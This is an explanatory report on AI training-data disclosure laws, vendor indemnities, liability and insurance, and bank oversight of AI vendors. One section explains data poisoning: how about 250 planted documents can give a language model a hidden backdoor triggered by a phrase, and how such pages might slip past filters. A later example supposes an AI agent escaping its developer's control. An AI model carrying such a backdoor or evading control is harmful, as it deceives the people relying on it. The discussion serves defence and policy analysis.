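Article 53 of the EU AI Act also requires developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, and open models are not exempt. The EU AI Office (2025), which oversees these rules, quoted the Act's aim in a presentation on its plans, saying that the summary should be "comprehensive in its scope rather than technically detailed". The summary is meant to help copyright holders enforce their rights while protecting developers' trade secrets.

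The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) contains the form developers fill in. They name the large public datasets they used and state whether they licensed data, used their customers' data or generated synthetic data. They also list the top 10% of web domains by volume of content supplied, with a shorter list for small companies. For the amount of text, they choose one of three ranges. The middle one runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), so two developers could choose the same range even if one used ten thousand times as much text as the other. A novelist can check whether a pirate site is among the listed domains, but can't find out from the summary whether a particular book was in the data.

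Developers must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. They must respect a website's refusal to let them collect its content if the refusal is machine-readable. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that it is still unclear what counts as a machine-readable refusal besides robots.txt.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on January 1, 2026, requires developers to post "high-level summaries" of the data used to train generative systems released since January 2022. The summaries must include 12 kinds of information (Goodwin, 2026). Among these are the data's sources, when the developer collected the data, whether it is still collecting, and whether the data includes copyrighted material or personal information (Tech Newsday, *Judge rejects xAI bid to block California AI training data transparency law*, 2026). The law does not define how detailed a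 summary has to be. If a developer answers the question about personal information with little more than "yes", our hospital will not learn whether that means public social media profiles or leaked medical records.

Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block the law three days before it took effect. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI's Challenge to California's AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes the law as modest and sets out xAI's two constitutional arguments, that the law forces the company to give up trade secrets and that it compels the company to speak. In March 2026, a federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that xAI had relied on generalisations and hypotheticals and had not shown that it was likely to win. xAI appealed, and CAIDP, a group that supports the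 law, said in *Training Data Transparency (AB 2013)* that it expected a ruling later in the year. The result also matters to buyers outside California, because they can read summaries that vendors post on public websites.

Neither law requires developers to disclose whether they removed detailed technical material on dangerous pathogens before training, although this is the disclosure that matters most for biological weapons. In the EU template, developers describe how they removed illegal content, but a virology paper can be legal and still help an attacker.

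### What pirated books cost Anthropic

In 2024, the writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for training its Claude models on pirated books. According to JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026), Judge William Alsup held that AI companies may train on books they have bought legally, but did not extend this to pirated ones. The court then allowed the three writers to sue on behalf of a class of copyright holders, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion. The US District Court for the Northern District of California approved the settlement in July 2026 (*Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement*, 2026). Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calls it the largest recovery ever in a copyright case and reports that several people have appealed against it.

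AI Law Wiki puts the settlement at roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000 works, which Anthropic had downloaded from two pirate libraries. At an assumed $20 a copy, buying 500,000 books would have cost $10 million, less than 1% of the settlement.

A provenance record would not have made the downloads lawful, and a developer can accurately list a pirate library as the source. But the standards also have a field for legal rights that someone must fill in. A reviewer who finds it empty has grounds to stop the project, though managers may ignore the objection.

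The authors sued only Anthropic, so our bank was in no danger of having to pay them for its use of Claude. The Next Web's *Judge signs off on Anthropic's $1.5bn book piracy settlement* notes that the deal did not settle the law for other developers, so a bank still has reason to ask where its vendor's data came from. Whether the vendor would pay if someone sued the bank depends on the indemnity in its contract, which a later section covers.

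Lawsuits like this one also discourage openness. Wan and colleagues give copyright litigation as one reason developers say so little about their data. Companies with the most to hide have the strongest reason to keep quiet, so voluntary disclosures probably make the industry look more careful than it is. This is a good argument for laws that require disclosure, like AB 2013, even if they are vague.

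### The promise not to train on customers' content

Vendors could in principle also train their models on customers' data, such as the loan applications that pass through the lending assistant, but enterprise vendors commonly promise not to. IBM, for example, reported to the index that it does not use customers' work on watsonx, its AI platform, to improve its models. It separately promises not to monitor or log what customers enter.

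Customers want this promise because models sometimes memorise parts of their training data and repeat them. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI had infringed copyright because its model reproduced song lyrics it had memorised, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*. A model is much more likely to memorise popular lyrics, which appear on thousands of websites, than a bank statement that appears once in its training data. Banks still don't want to risk a model revealing an applicant's income to a stranger.

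The bank should check that the promise covers uploaded files and the model's answers as well as typed questions. It should also look for exceptions, such as conversations that staff send to the vendor as feedback. The promise also has to cover the whole supply chain. If the lending vendor rents its model from a developer, the vendor's promise does not bind that developer, so the bank needs to know the terms of the contract between them.

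Customers have almost no way to check that a vendor keeps this promise. An auditor with access to the training data could look for customers' files among the sources, as Schellman could have done at IBM. Otherwise, customers rely on the contract and on the vendor's fear of losing them if it gets caught. Mistakes are also hard to undo, because deleting a file does not change a model that has already been trained on it. Wan and colleagues found that the privacy policies of several developers, including Amazon and Google, do not explain whether or how they remove a user's data from the training data on request.

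### Would these records reveal poisoned data?

Provenance could also help with safety, because an attacker can corrupt a model through its training data (data poisoning). The attacker plants documents where a developer is likely to collect them, and training on them gives the model a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only in response to a particular trigger. A poisoned lending assistant might pass every test the bank runs but describe any applicant as low-risk if the application contains a certain odd phrase.

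*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that about 250 malicious documents were enough to poison models of every size tested, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. The models were trained on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, and the largest saw more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. If each document was 1,000 tokens long, the poison made up one part in 24,000 of the smallest dataset and about one part in a million of the largest. This contradicts the assumption in earlier research that an attacker had to control a certain percentage of the training data, which would make the largest models the hardest to poison because they learn from the most text. The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training that an application vendor might carry out itself.

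The main experiments used a fairly harmless backdoor, which made the models produce gibberish. A backdoor that quietly favours certain loan applicants, or helps with a weapon, might take more documents. The models were also trained on far less data than commercial models are. IBM's Granite 3 model has 8 billion parameters, within the range tested, but IBM trained it on 12 trillion tokens, about 46 times as many as in the largest experiment. It is an open question whether 250 documents would still be enough at that scale, though the trend gives developers little reason to feel safe.

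The public records described above would almost certainly not reveal such an attack. The EU summary lists the domains that supplied the most content, but an attacker could use an obscure site or spread a few pages across popular ones. California's summary is even less detailed. The Data & Trust Alliance's standards describe whole datasets, so an entry could correctly name FineWeb as the source without revealing 250 poisoned pages inside it.

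A developer's filters have a better chance of catching poisoned pages. IBM removes near-identical documents, so 250 copies of one poisoned page would be reduced to one. It also drops pages with too many symbols or low quality scores, which might catch gibberish. IBM Research's *How IBM Granite became a leader in responsible AI* adds that researchers can check new web data against a list of state-backed disinformation sites. But someone who wrote 250 different, fluent pages and posted them on ordinary websites might get past all these filters. IBM could test this by planting harmless examples in its own data and counting how many get through.

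Provenance records are more useful once somebody has discovered an attack. If a researcher finds a backdoor in one model and traces it to a dataset, a developer with good records can identify the other models trained on that dataset and warn the customers who use them. IBM Research lists this as a benefit of structured records. IBM also signs its Granite 4.0 models cryptographically, according to TechRepublic, which lets a buyer check that nobody has altered a model since IBM signed it. The signature doesn't protect against poisoned training data, because the backdoor would already be in the model when IBM signed it.

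Google told the index team that disclosing its training data and how it acquires it could help attackers poison the data. The argument has some merit, because a list of the sites a developer collects from also shows attackers where to plant documents. But attackers can already guess that developers collect Wikipedia and other large public sites. The argument also applies only to publishing the list, so Google could still show its full records to an auditor in confidence, as IBM did. The auditor would need more than the skills for an ISO/IEC 42001 audit, because finding 250 bad documents among billions is a research problem even with complete records.

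## Who pays when an AI product causes a loss?

Certificates and disclosures help a bank choose a vendor, but the contract determines who pays if the product causes a loss. Enterprise AI vendors generally promise to cover copyright claims over their models' output, often without limit. They usually cap their liability to the customer for wrong answers at no more than a year's fees. Third parties hurt by misuse of a model have no contract with the vendor, so they have to sue, and the damages from a catastrophe could far exceed any vendor's assets.

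### How copyright indemnities became standard

When companies began selling generative AI, they mostly left customers to bear the legal risk of using its output. In 2023, artists, authors and a photo agency sued several developers, and business customers worried that they would be sued too. Microsoft (2023) responded in September by promising to defend commercial customers of its Copilot assistants against intellectual property claims over the assistants' output. It then extended the promise to companies that build products on OpenAI's models through its Azure OpenAI service, provided that they adopted certain safeguards. Google Cloud offered two indemnities, one for claims about its training data and one for claims about output.

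Anthropic offered its enterprise customers protection against copyright claims in December 2023. Adobe, Shutterstock, OpenAI and IBM had already made similar promises, according to the law firm Proskauer's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*. Proskauer notes that users of free versions generally get no such protection.

The promise to defend customers against copyright claims probably costs a developer less than it appears to. A developer has to defend its training methods in court anyway, as Anthropic did before its $1.5 billion settlement with authors, and it can reuse the same arguments for a customer. It can also reduce the risk for all its customers at once by filtering output. It has much less control over losses from bad loans, which depend on how much a bank lends and how carefully its staff check the AI's summaries.

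### What Anthropic promises

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* treat these two risks very differently. Under section K.1, Anthropic will defend a customer against claims that the customer's paid use of the service, or the resulting output, violates someone's intellectual property rights. It will also pay the judgment or any settlement it has approved. This also covers the data Anthropic used for training, so if an author sued a bank simply for using a model trained on a pirated copy of their book, Anthropic would have to defend the bank.

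Under Section K.3, Anthropic owes nothing to the extent that a claim arises from the customer's inputs, from changes the customer made to the output, or from combining the output with technology or content from elsewhere. The section also excludes uses that the customer should have known were infringing, and certain patent and trademark claims.

A broad reading of the exclusion for combinations would leave our bank with little protection, because a lending assistant always combines the model's output with the vendor's software and the bank's files. The words "to the extent" should limit the exclusion to the part of a claim that the combination caused, but a careful buyer would ask for clearer wording.

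Under section L.2, Anthropic provides the service "as is" and does not promise that its output is accurate or complete. Under section L.3, neither side owes the other for lost profits or other indirect losses. For everything else, the most either side can owe the other is the fees the customer paid in the previous 12 months. This liability cap applies even if Anthropic was negligent.

The cap does not apply to the indemnities. Anthropic could therefore owe millions over a copyright claim against a customer that had spent $50,000, but no more than $50,000 if a wrong answer ruined that customer's business. Customers must also defend Anthropic, without a cap, against claims about the data they put in or about use that breaks Anthropic's rules.

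### What Microsoft requires in return

Microsoft calls its promise the Customer Copyright Commitment. Some of its products, such as Microsoft 365 Copilot, have fixed safety systems, so customers have nothing extra to set up. Other products let customers change the model's instructions or safety settings, and customers using them must follow a separate list of safeguards to stay protected. SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026), a licensing consultancy's review of the August changes, explains that customers must follow these safeguards even if they leave the default settings alone.

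Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* requires Azure OpenAI customers to include in their product a system prompt (a standing instruction that the model receives before the user's question) telling the model to avoid copyright infringement. Customers must also test the product for output that reproduces other people's work, fix any significant continuing problem and keep a report. If someone sues, the customer must give Microsoft the report and show that it met the other conditions.

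The required filters depend on the product. A writing assistant must block text that matches known protected material, as well as jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A coding assistant can label matching code instead of blocking it, if the customer complies with the licence cited in the label. Customers can also let users read text while the filter is still checking it, but Microsoft does not cover text that the filter flags late.

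Suppose our lending vendor builds its assistant on Azure OpenAI. The filter keeps blocking standard legal wording in letters to applicants, so an engineer sets it to label matches instead of blocking them. If the letters count as open text generation, the vendor could lose its protection against copyright claims, even though every letter might still be accurate, and the bank would not find out unless it asked.

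Microsoft usually gives customers six months to adopt a new safeguard for an existing service, but a requirement for a new service can apply from the first day. A vendor therefore needs to record its settings and the rules in force at the time. The terms change often, and Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* (2026) lists another clarification of its AI terms on November 15.

Protection also depends on which model a customer chooses. Microsoft extends its commitment to Anthropic's models when they run inside covered products such as Microsoft 365 Copilot. But according to SAMexpert's *Microsoft Product Terms Update* (2026) for June, the commitment doesn't cover output from an outside model that a customer connects to Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, unless the model runs in Azure OpenAI with the required safeguards.

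Microsoft also sells other developers' models through Foundry, its platform for building AI products, with extra terms for some of them. Mistral promises to defend customers against claims that its models infringe intellectual property. Meta and the image-model developer Black Forest Labs instead require customers to indemnify them. A customer that switches from a Mistral model to a Meta model could lose Mistral's protection and have to indemnify Meta.

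Berry (2025), in *Trust but Verify Your Data in Microsoft’s AI Services*, concludes that few customers will meet the conditions for Microsoft's protection. That conclusion seems too pessimistic for Copilot, which leaves little for customers to configure. It is more plausible for companies that build their own products, because they have to prove what they did. Such a company might run the right tests in 2026 but be unable to find the report when someone sues in 2029.

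### How other vendors compare

The table covers five more vendors. OpenAI's promise about output is in its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, and its cap is in the May 2025 version of its general agreement. Google Cloud's cap comes from the *Provision record* by ConductAtlas, a service that tracks contract terms. IBM and Cohere sell largely through negotiated contracts, so a buyer needs to check the signed version.

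| Vendor | What the copyright promise covers | Notable limits on that promise | Cap on most other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Output from its API and enterprise products | Ignored safety features, altered or combined output, beta products | Payments in the past 12 months, except for gross negligence or wilful misconduct |
| Google Cloud | Training data, and output from listed products and Google models | Preview products | 12 months' fees |
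| AWS | Output from listed AWS services and Amazon models | Disabled filters, infringement caused by customisation, missing records | 12 months' payments for the service that caused the loss |
| IBM | Models that IBM developed | Other developers' models | Depends on the signed contract |
| Cohere | Output, for enterprise customers | Depends on the signed contract | Depends on the signed contract |

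AWS caps its liability at a year's fees for the service that failed. A hospital that paid AWS $5 million a year in total, but only $80,000 for that service, could recover at most $80,000.

Protection also depends on which services a vendor lists as covered. AWS's list includes HealthScribe, which drafts clinical notes from recorded visits, so our hospital would be protected against copyright claims if it chose that tool. ConductAtlas' *Change record* (2026) shows that AWS added three more services in August. But AWS treats other developers' models on its Bedrock platform as third-party content, and its *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* says that the seller's licence may apply. A hospital that rents one of those models through AWS should look for an indemnity in the seller's terms.

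Customers get the least protection on preview products. Google Cloud offers no indemnity for them and generally limits its liability to $25,000 or the usual cap, whichever is lower. A bank should keep preview products out of its lending process.

OpenAI also holds financial firms responsible for decisions they make with its financial products. It requires clinicians to verify its healthcare product's output and doesn't allow them to rely mainly on it when making decisions about a patient. If a customer gives an agent authority to act, OpenAI holds the customer responsible for the agent's actions, including purchases. So if an agent pays the wrong supplier $100,000, the customer usually bears the loss.

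### Three claims

Suppose our lending vendor runs its assistant on Claude and has copied Anthropic's terms into its own contract with the bank. The bank pays the vendor $2 million a year, and the vendor pays Anthropic $400,000.

**An author sues over a letter.** The bank uploads a newsletter about farm finance so that the assistant can explain crop loans. The assistant then writes an applicant a letter that reproduces two of the newsletter's paragraphs, and the newsletter's author sues the bank for $300,000. If the assistant copied the text from the upload, the bank has to pay, because the vendor's indemnity excludes the customer's inputs. In that case, the bank must also defend the vendor if the author sues it. If the text came from Claude's training data, the vendor has to defend the bank and pay any award, without a cap.

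If the letter contained one paragraph from each source, the two companies would have to split the bill. The bank would need the uploaded file, the prompt and the original output to argue for its share. Keeping such records is a condition of AWS's indemnity and is sensible under any contract.

The bank should also check whether the vendor can afford to keep its promise. Anthropic's indemnity protects the vendor, which is Anthropic's customer, but does not mention the vendor's own customers. If the author sues only the bank and the vendor has no money, the bank may be unable to recover its loss from anyone.

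**The bank makes bad loans.** An update makes the assistant omit second mortgages from its summaries. Loan officers don't notice for eight months, and the bank loses $40 million on borrowers it would otherwise have rejected. The copyright indemnity doesn't cover this loss, the vendor never promised accurate summaries, and the contract made the bank responsible for checking them.

The bank might still show that the vendor broke another promise or was negligent, but it could then recover at most $2 million (5% of its loss). The vendor would probably argue that loan losses are indirect, and if that argument succeeded, it would owe nothing. The vendor's own claim against Anthropic could not exceed $400,000. Under OpenAI's terms, the cap would not apply if the bank proved gross negligence, but an ordinary testing mistake would not be enough.

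The cap is defensible, but it gives the vendor little reason to pay for expensive testing. A vendor that earns $2 million from a contract cannot insure a bank's whole loan book at that price, and the bank decides how much to lend and how closely to check. But the bank can't inspect the model, and the vendor is better placed to test an update. Even if a $3 million testing programme would have prevented the loss, it would have cost the vendor more than it could ever have owed this bank. The vendor might still run the tests to keep its customers.

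**Misuse of the same model harms strangers.** If a terrorist group used Claude through another company's chatbot to help plan an attack that killed thousands of people, the bank in our example would almost certainly owe nothing, because it had no part in the attack. The victims would have no contract with Anthropic or the chatbot company, so they couldn't claim under an indemnity. They could still sue, and Anthropic's liability cap wouldn't bind them because they never agreed to it.

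They would have to show that one of the companies failed to take reasonable care and that this failure led to their injuries. The companies would answer that the terrorists caused the deaths. Courts have decided very few cases about AI-assisted crime, so it is hard to predict who would win.

The companies' contract could then shift the cost between them. Anthropic's terms require a customer to defend it against claims related to use that breaks its rules, including use by the customer's users, except to the extent that Anthropic's own wilful misconduct or breach of the law gave rise to the claim. AWS's terms go further and require customers to cover claims concerning any use of its services by them or their users. A chatbot start-up with $5 million could therefore have unlimited liability to a much larger company, though in practice it would go bankrupt.

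### Can the bank buy insurance instead?

Most older business insurance policies did not mention AI, so it was unclear whether they covered harm from it. Insurers have begun to clarify this, often by excluding AI. In January 2026, Verisk, a company that writes standard policy wording for US insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One removes cover for injuries, property damage, and harms such as defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for harms such as defamation. The US insurer W. R. Berkley has written a much broader exclusion for professional and directors' liability policies.

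These exclusions are optional, so two banks with the same broker could end up with different cover. Our bank should check both its own policies and its vendor's at each renewal.

Insurers are particularly worried about many customers making claims at once. They can cover house fires because one fire rarely affects houses in other cities. But if 5,000 lenders use the same model and a single faulty update costs each of them $10 million, the total loss is $50 billion. An insurer that spread its policies across every US state could still face claims from all of them.

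A few companies sell insurance designed for AI. Munich Re, a German reinsurer, has insured the performance of AI products since 2018. Armilla, a Canadian company that works with insurers at Lloyd's of London, launched a policy in 2025 that can pay when a product performs much worse than it did in an initial assessment, so one bad answer is not enough for a claim. Coverage limits on such policies have generally been in the tens of millions of dollars.

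Suppose our bank had a $10 million policy that paid if serious mistakes rose from one summary in 200 to more than one in 100. If the faulty update pushed the mistake rate past that threshold, the bank could recover $10 million from the insurer and perhaps $2 million from the vendor, and would still lose at least $28 million. If the rate reached only one in 120, the insurer would pay nothing, even if the mistakes involved the bank's largest loans.

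AIUC, the start-up behind the AIUC-1 standard, tries to link insurance to testing. A vendor's results on the AIUC-1 tests help determine whether it can get cover and on what terms. In principle, this improves on an ordinary certificate because an insurer has to pay claims when a product fails, which gives it a reason to make the tests harder, while an auditor keeps its fee either way. How strong that reason is for AIUC depends on how much of the loss it passes to the insurers it works with.

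After a few years of claims over wrong refunds and leaked records, insurers should know which tests predict those problems. They have no claims from AI catastrophes, so they would base any price for that risk on expert judgement and models.

### Losses larger than a company's assets

The economist Steven Shavell pointed out in 1986 that a company can't pay more than it owns, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra reason to prevent losses above that amount.

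A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in assets is considering a $200 million safety programme that would reduce the chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe by one in 1,000. The programme would save society an expected $1 billion (0.001 × $1 trillion), well above its cost. But the developer can lose only its $50 billion, so its own expected saving is $50 million (0.001 × $50 billion). A developer that considered only its legal liability would not spend the $200 million.

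Real developers have reasons besides liability to be careful. Their managers would face the catastrophe too, and governments might shut a developer down after a much smaller incident. The argument shows only that liability alone is too weak to make developers careful enough. Liability may also be weaker than the example suggests, because victims sometimes lose good cases and managers may care more about next year than about a remote danger.

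One response is to require developers to buy insurance. The insurer would charge for the risk every year, so the developer would pay for some of it before anything went wrong. The developer would adopt a safety programme if it reduced the premium by more than the programme cost. The insurer could also demand inspections and refuse to renew the policy if it did not like the results.

But insurers have limited assets too. Hurricane Katrina cost them roughly $100 billion in today's money, a tenth of the loss in the example, and that was shared among many companies. A legal requirement to buy insurance would have to be capped at an amount insurers could pay, and the developer would again have little financial reason to prevent losses above it. If no insurer would sell the policy, the requirement would amount to a ban. Some people would welcome a ban on a model nobody can show to be safe, but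 a handful of insurers would then have a great deal of power over AI development.

As another response, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts award punitive damages, which are payments beyond the victim's actual loss, when an AI system causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. Courts could then charge the developer for the risk it took while it still has money to pay.

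Suppose an AI agent escapes its developer's control and does $1 million of damage before someone stops it. A court finds that the same failure had a one in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. The developer could have paid only $50 billion of that, leaving $950 billion unpaid. The punitive award would be one ten-thousandth of the unpaid amount, or $95 million.

This idea is attractive because developers could learn from near misses, which should be more common than catastrophes. But a lawsuit requires a real loss, and many near misses hurt nobody. Judges and juries would also have to guess at the one-in-10,000 figure, and an honest expert could defend one 100 times higher or lower. In the United States, the Constitution is another obstacle, because the Supreme Court held in 2003 that punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation will seldom be lawful, which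 would allow about $9 million here. Legislatures could instead impose fines for near misses, which wouldn't require a victim.

Nuclear power offers a third model. Under the US Price-Anderson Act of 1957, as amended, the operator of each large reactor must carry about $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all such reactors contribute up to about $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to roughly $16 billion. Congress would have to decide how to handle losses beyond that. Cristian Trout, who studies AI insurance, drew on this precedent in 2024 to argue that frontier developers should be liable, up to a limit, for catastrophic events even without proof of negligence, and should have to insure that liability.

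A pool would compensate victims more reliably than one bankrupt developer could. It would also give each developer a reason to care about its rivals' safety, because each would help pay for the others' accidents. But the United States has only a few leading AI developers to share the cost, compared with more than 90 nuclear reactors. If five developers each committed $20 billion, the pool would hold $100 billion, a tenth of the loss in the example.

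The nuclear pool has never had to cover a worst-case accident. Insurers paid about $71 million after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. The Japanese government's estimate of the cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster was more than ten times what the American pool could raise. The United States relies on regulation rather than the pool to keep reactors safe. An operator needs a licence before it can start a reactor, and government inspectors can order it to shut one down.

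## What can a bank inspect and demand?

Enterprise contracts leave a bank with most of the loss when an AI product fails, so our bank has good reason to examine the lending assistant for itself. The bank can test the assistant's answers in detail and ask for reports on the vendor's security. It can seldom inspect the developer that trained the model, and the standard contracts that allow a visit mainly cover how the developer handles customers' data. European law gives banks stronger rights than US guidance does, but only for their more important services.

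### How banks check their models

Banks used mathematical models long before generative AI, for example to score borrowers and to estimate losses in a recession. A faulty or misused model can cost a bank a lot of money, and preventing this is called model risk management. Suppose our bank also has an older scoring model, which estimates an applicant's chance of default from their income, debts and payment history.

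The bank first needs an inventory of its models, with enough detail to judge the risk of each. The entry for the scoring model might name its owner, the loans it affects and its known weaknesses. An inventory also helps the bank notice when several models depend on the same data, since errors in that data could affect them all.

Before using the model, the bank normally validates it, which means checking that it is sound and performs as expected for its intended use. The validators review whether the design makes sense, known as its conceptual soundness. They might ask why the model gives so much weight to time spent at one address, or whether data from a boom can predict defaults in a recession. They also compare the model's estimates with what happened, which is called outcomes analysis. If the model gave each of 1,000 borrowers a 3% chance of default and 60 defaulted, twice as many as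 expected, the validators should find out why. After launch, the bank monitors the model by repeating such checks as customers and the economy change.

All of this depends on effective challenge, which is critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to force changes to a model. A junior analyst who finds a serious fault might be overruled by a head of lending whose bonus depends on the launch, while a senior executive with the power to stop the launch might not understand the statistics.

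### The guidance of April 2026

From 2011, US banks followed a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On April 17, 2026, the three federal bank regulators replaced it with the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2. The regulators expect the new guidance to matter mostly to banks with over $30 billion in assets, such as ours. It keeps the practices described above but sets no enforceable standards, and failure to follow it "will not result in supervisory criticism". Regulators can still act if poor control of models leads a bank to break the law or do something unsafe.

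A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". Banks should use their general risk management practices to decide what controls these systems need. So the guidance covers our bank's scoring model but not its lending assistant. If the assistant misreads an applicant's income on a payslip and passes it to the scoring model, the model will use the wrong income, so the bank would be wise to validate both.

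The guidance also has a short section on vendor products. The regulators accept that a vendor may keep its code, data and methods secret, but hold that the same principles apply. A bank should try to understand the product's design, development data and performance, have its own staff or outsiders validate it, and keep checking that it is accurate. If the vendor customises the product, the bank should document and justify the changes. The section does not explain what the bank should do if the vendor refuses to help.

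Bankers have complained about the exclusion. In American Banker, the opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* objects that banks have to resolve most concerns about AI agents on their own. A second opinion article there, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, warns banks that they are still responsible for the risks. Both points are fair. Cautious banks will probably do much the same work as before, but the exclusion gives others an excuse to do less.

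### What examiners look for

The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC, 2026), which supervises national banks, wrote in April that the regulators would soon issue a request for information on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and agents. As of early December, they do not appear to have issued it.

In the meantime, the OCC published its own framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), on November 4. Following an executive order, the OCC now uses "super intelligence" for what it used to call artificial intelligence. The framework is aimed mainly at the generative and agentic systems that SR 26-2 leaves out. Under it, examiners consider how much harm a failure could do rather than how advanced the technology is. For example, the OCC says a simple agent that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps staff write internal drafts. Our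 lending assistant falls between the two, since it makes no decisions but loan officers rely on its summaries.

The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). It describes what a bank "may" do, such as recording a system's permitted uses before launch and after each major change, and tracking rare but harmful errors as well as average performance. A bank may also adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation when a supplier keeps updating the model. Our bank could use this freedom to test every update or to justify testing less.

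State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks. In September, their umbrella group published questions, document lists and risk tiers for examiners, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026). Federal examiners had begun asking about AI in routine examinations by June, according to PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026). Sexton's *Bank regulators ramp up AI scrutiny in lending and underwriting* (2026) reports that lawyers expect mortgage brokers to face similar questions.

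Harker (2026) argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners have usable tools even without new rules, but they may have less power to insist on changes. Sanneh (2026) reports in *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures* that in August 2026 the OCC and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) directed examiners to focus on material financial risks. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee has asked regulators to drop policies that make it harder to criticise banks, warning that such policies could obstruct oversight of AI risks. The concern is reasonable because, if the lending assistant gets 250 summaries a year seriously wrong, the applicants could suffer badly while the bank's finances barely change.

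### Contract rights in the United States

The 2023 interagency guidance on third-party relationships covers generative AI products. It suggests that banks negotiate for the right to audit a vendor, receive its audit reports and have problems fixed. It does not bind vendors, but it helps banks bargain with them.

*Third Party Risk Management* (2026) is a report by the Consumer Bankers Association and three other industry groups, based partly on a roundtable with banks, regulators and technology companies, including Anthropic. Banks at the roundtable said they pointed to passages in regulators' guidance when a vendor resisted a request. They feared that regulators would shorten this guidance, as they had shortened the guidance on models, and leave banks with nothing specific to cite.

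Some vendors fail to answer because they are new to banking and do not know what regulators expect banks to ask. Large suppliers usually know, but a bank may still be unable to get their test results or performance data. The OCC (2025) acknowledged that mergers among essential suppliers, including AI providers, can weaken small banks' bargaining power.

The industry groups want regulators to stop criticising banks for lacking information they cannot obtain commercially. They also want a bank's duty of oversight to cover only the companies it has contracts with, because some banks would face legal obstacles even in asking to see a vendor's contract with its own supplier. It is unfair to punish a bank for a developer's refusal to share information. But under the second proposal, our bank would only have to check that its vendor checks the developer. The vendor in our example pays the developer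 $400,000 a year, so it is unlikely to get answers that a bank with $100 billion in assets could not.

Regulators could also seek information directly from the developer. The Bank Service Company Act lets federal bank regulators examine companies that provide certain services to banks, so one examination could serve thousands of customers. The industry groups suggest that banks report vendors that withhold information, which would help regulators decide whom to examine. The groups do not recommend relying on the Act yet, because regulators have too few examiners and it is unclear which technology companies the Act covers. ABA Banking Journal (2026) reports that the American Bankers Association has also asked regulators to examine a wider range of suppliers. Banks rarely ask for more government inspection, so these requests suggest that they have had little success getting information from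 vendors on their own.

### Contract rights in Europe and Singapore

The European Union makes some of these rights compulsory through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025 and sets rules for the technology that banks, insurers and other financial firms buy. If a service supports a "critical or important" function, the contract must let the firm, its chosen auditor and its regulator inspect the provider without restriction, including on site. If an inspection would affect other customers' rights, the two sides can agree on another form of assurance.

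The firm must also have and test an exit plan for such a service. The contract must include a transition period during which the provider keeps the service running. For our lending assistant, the plan might be to move to another vendor within 90 days and have loan officers read the applications themselves in the meantime.

DORA's detailed rules also allow pooled audits, where several customers share one inspection. If 40 banks each sent three auditors to the same developer, the developer would host 120 people asking much the same questions. A pool could instead send six specialists, including some who understand how developers train models, and share the cost. Firms may also use certificates and the provider's own audit reports, but for critical functions they cannot rely on these alone indefinitely.

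A bank's strongest rights depend on how it classifies the service. If our bank had a Frankfurt subsidiary whose staff could easily manage without the assistant for a month, the subsidiary might decide that the assistant does not support a critical function. DORA would then not require unrestricted inspection rights.

EU authorities also oversee critical technology providers directly. They can demand documents, inspect premises and make recommendations. If a provider refuses to cooperate with an investigation, they can fine it up to 1% of its average daily worldwide turnover each day for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but as a last resort, national regulators can make financial firms stop using the service. In November 2025, the authorities named the first 19 critical providers, including AWS, Google Cloud, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list.

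Britain has similar expectations. Since 2022, the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, has expected contracts for important outsourced services to include audit rights. It accepts pooled audits and expects exit plans that would work even if the supplier collapsed. Since May 2024, its principles on model risk have applied to banks with permission to calculate their capital requirements using their own models. The principles define a model broadly enough to include systems with qualitative output, such as a written summary, and do not exclude generative AI. A large British bank would therefore find it harder than ours to argue that a lending assistant is not a model.

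The Monetary Authority of Singapore brought in binding outsourcing rules for banks in December 2024, including audit rights for important services. In November 2025, it proposed guidelines on AI risk that would also cover generative AI and agents.

Some participants at the American roundtable considered the EU and Singapore rules too prescriptive, especially about subcontractors. Complying with such rules costs money, which may burden small banks most. But the developer of our assistant's model is a subcontractor, and the bank knows less about it than about any other company in the chain.

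### What the vendors grant in practice

A bank that accepts OpenAI's or Anthropic's standard terms will mostly receive documents. Both companies' data terms also allow an audit, but the conditions make it expensive and limit its scope.

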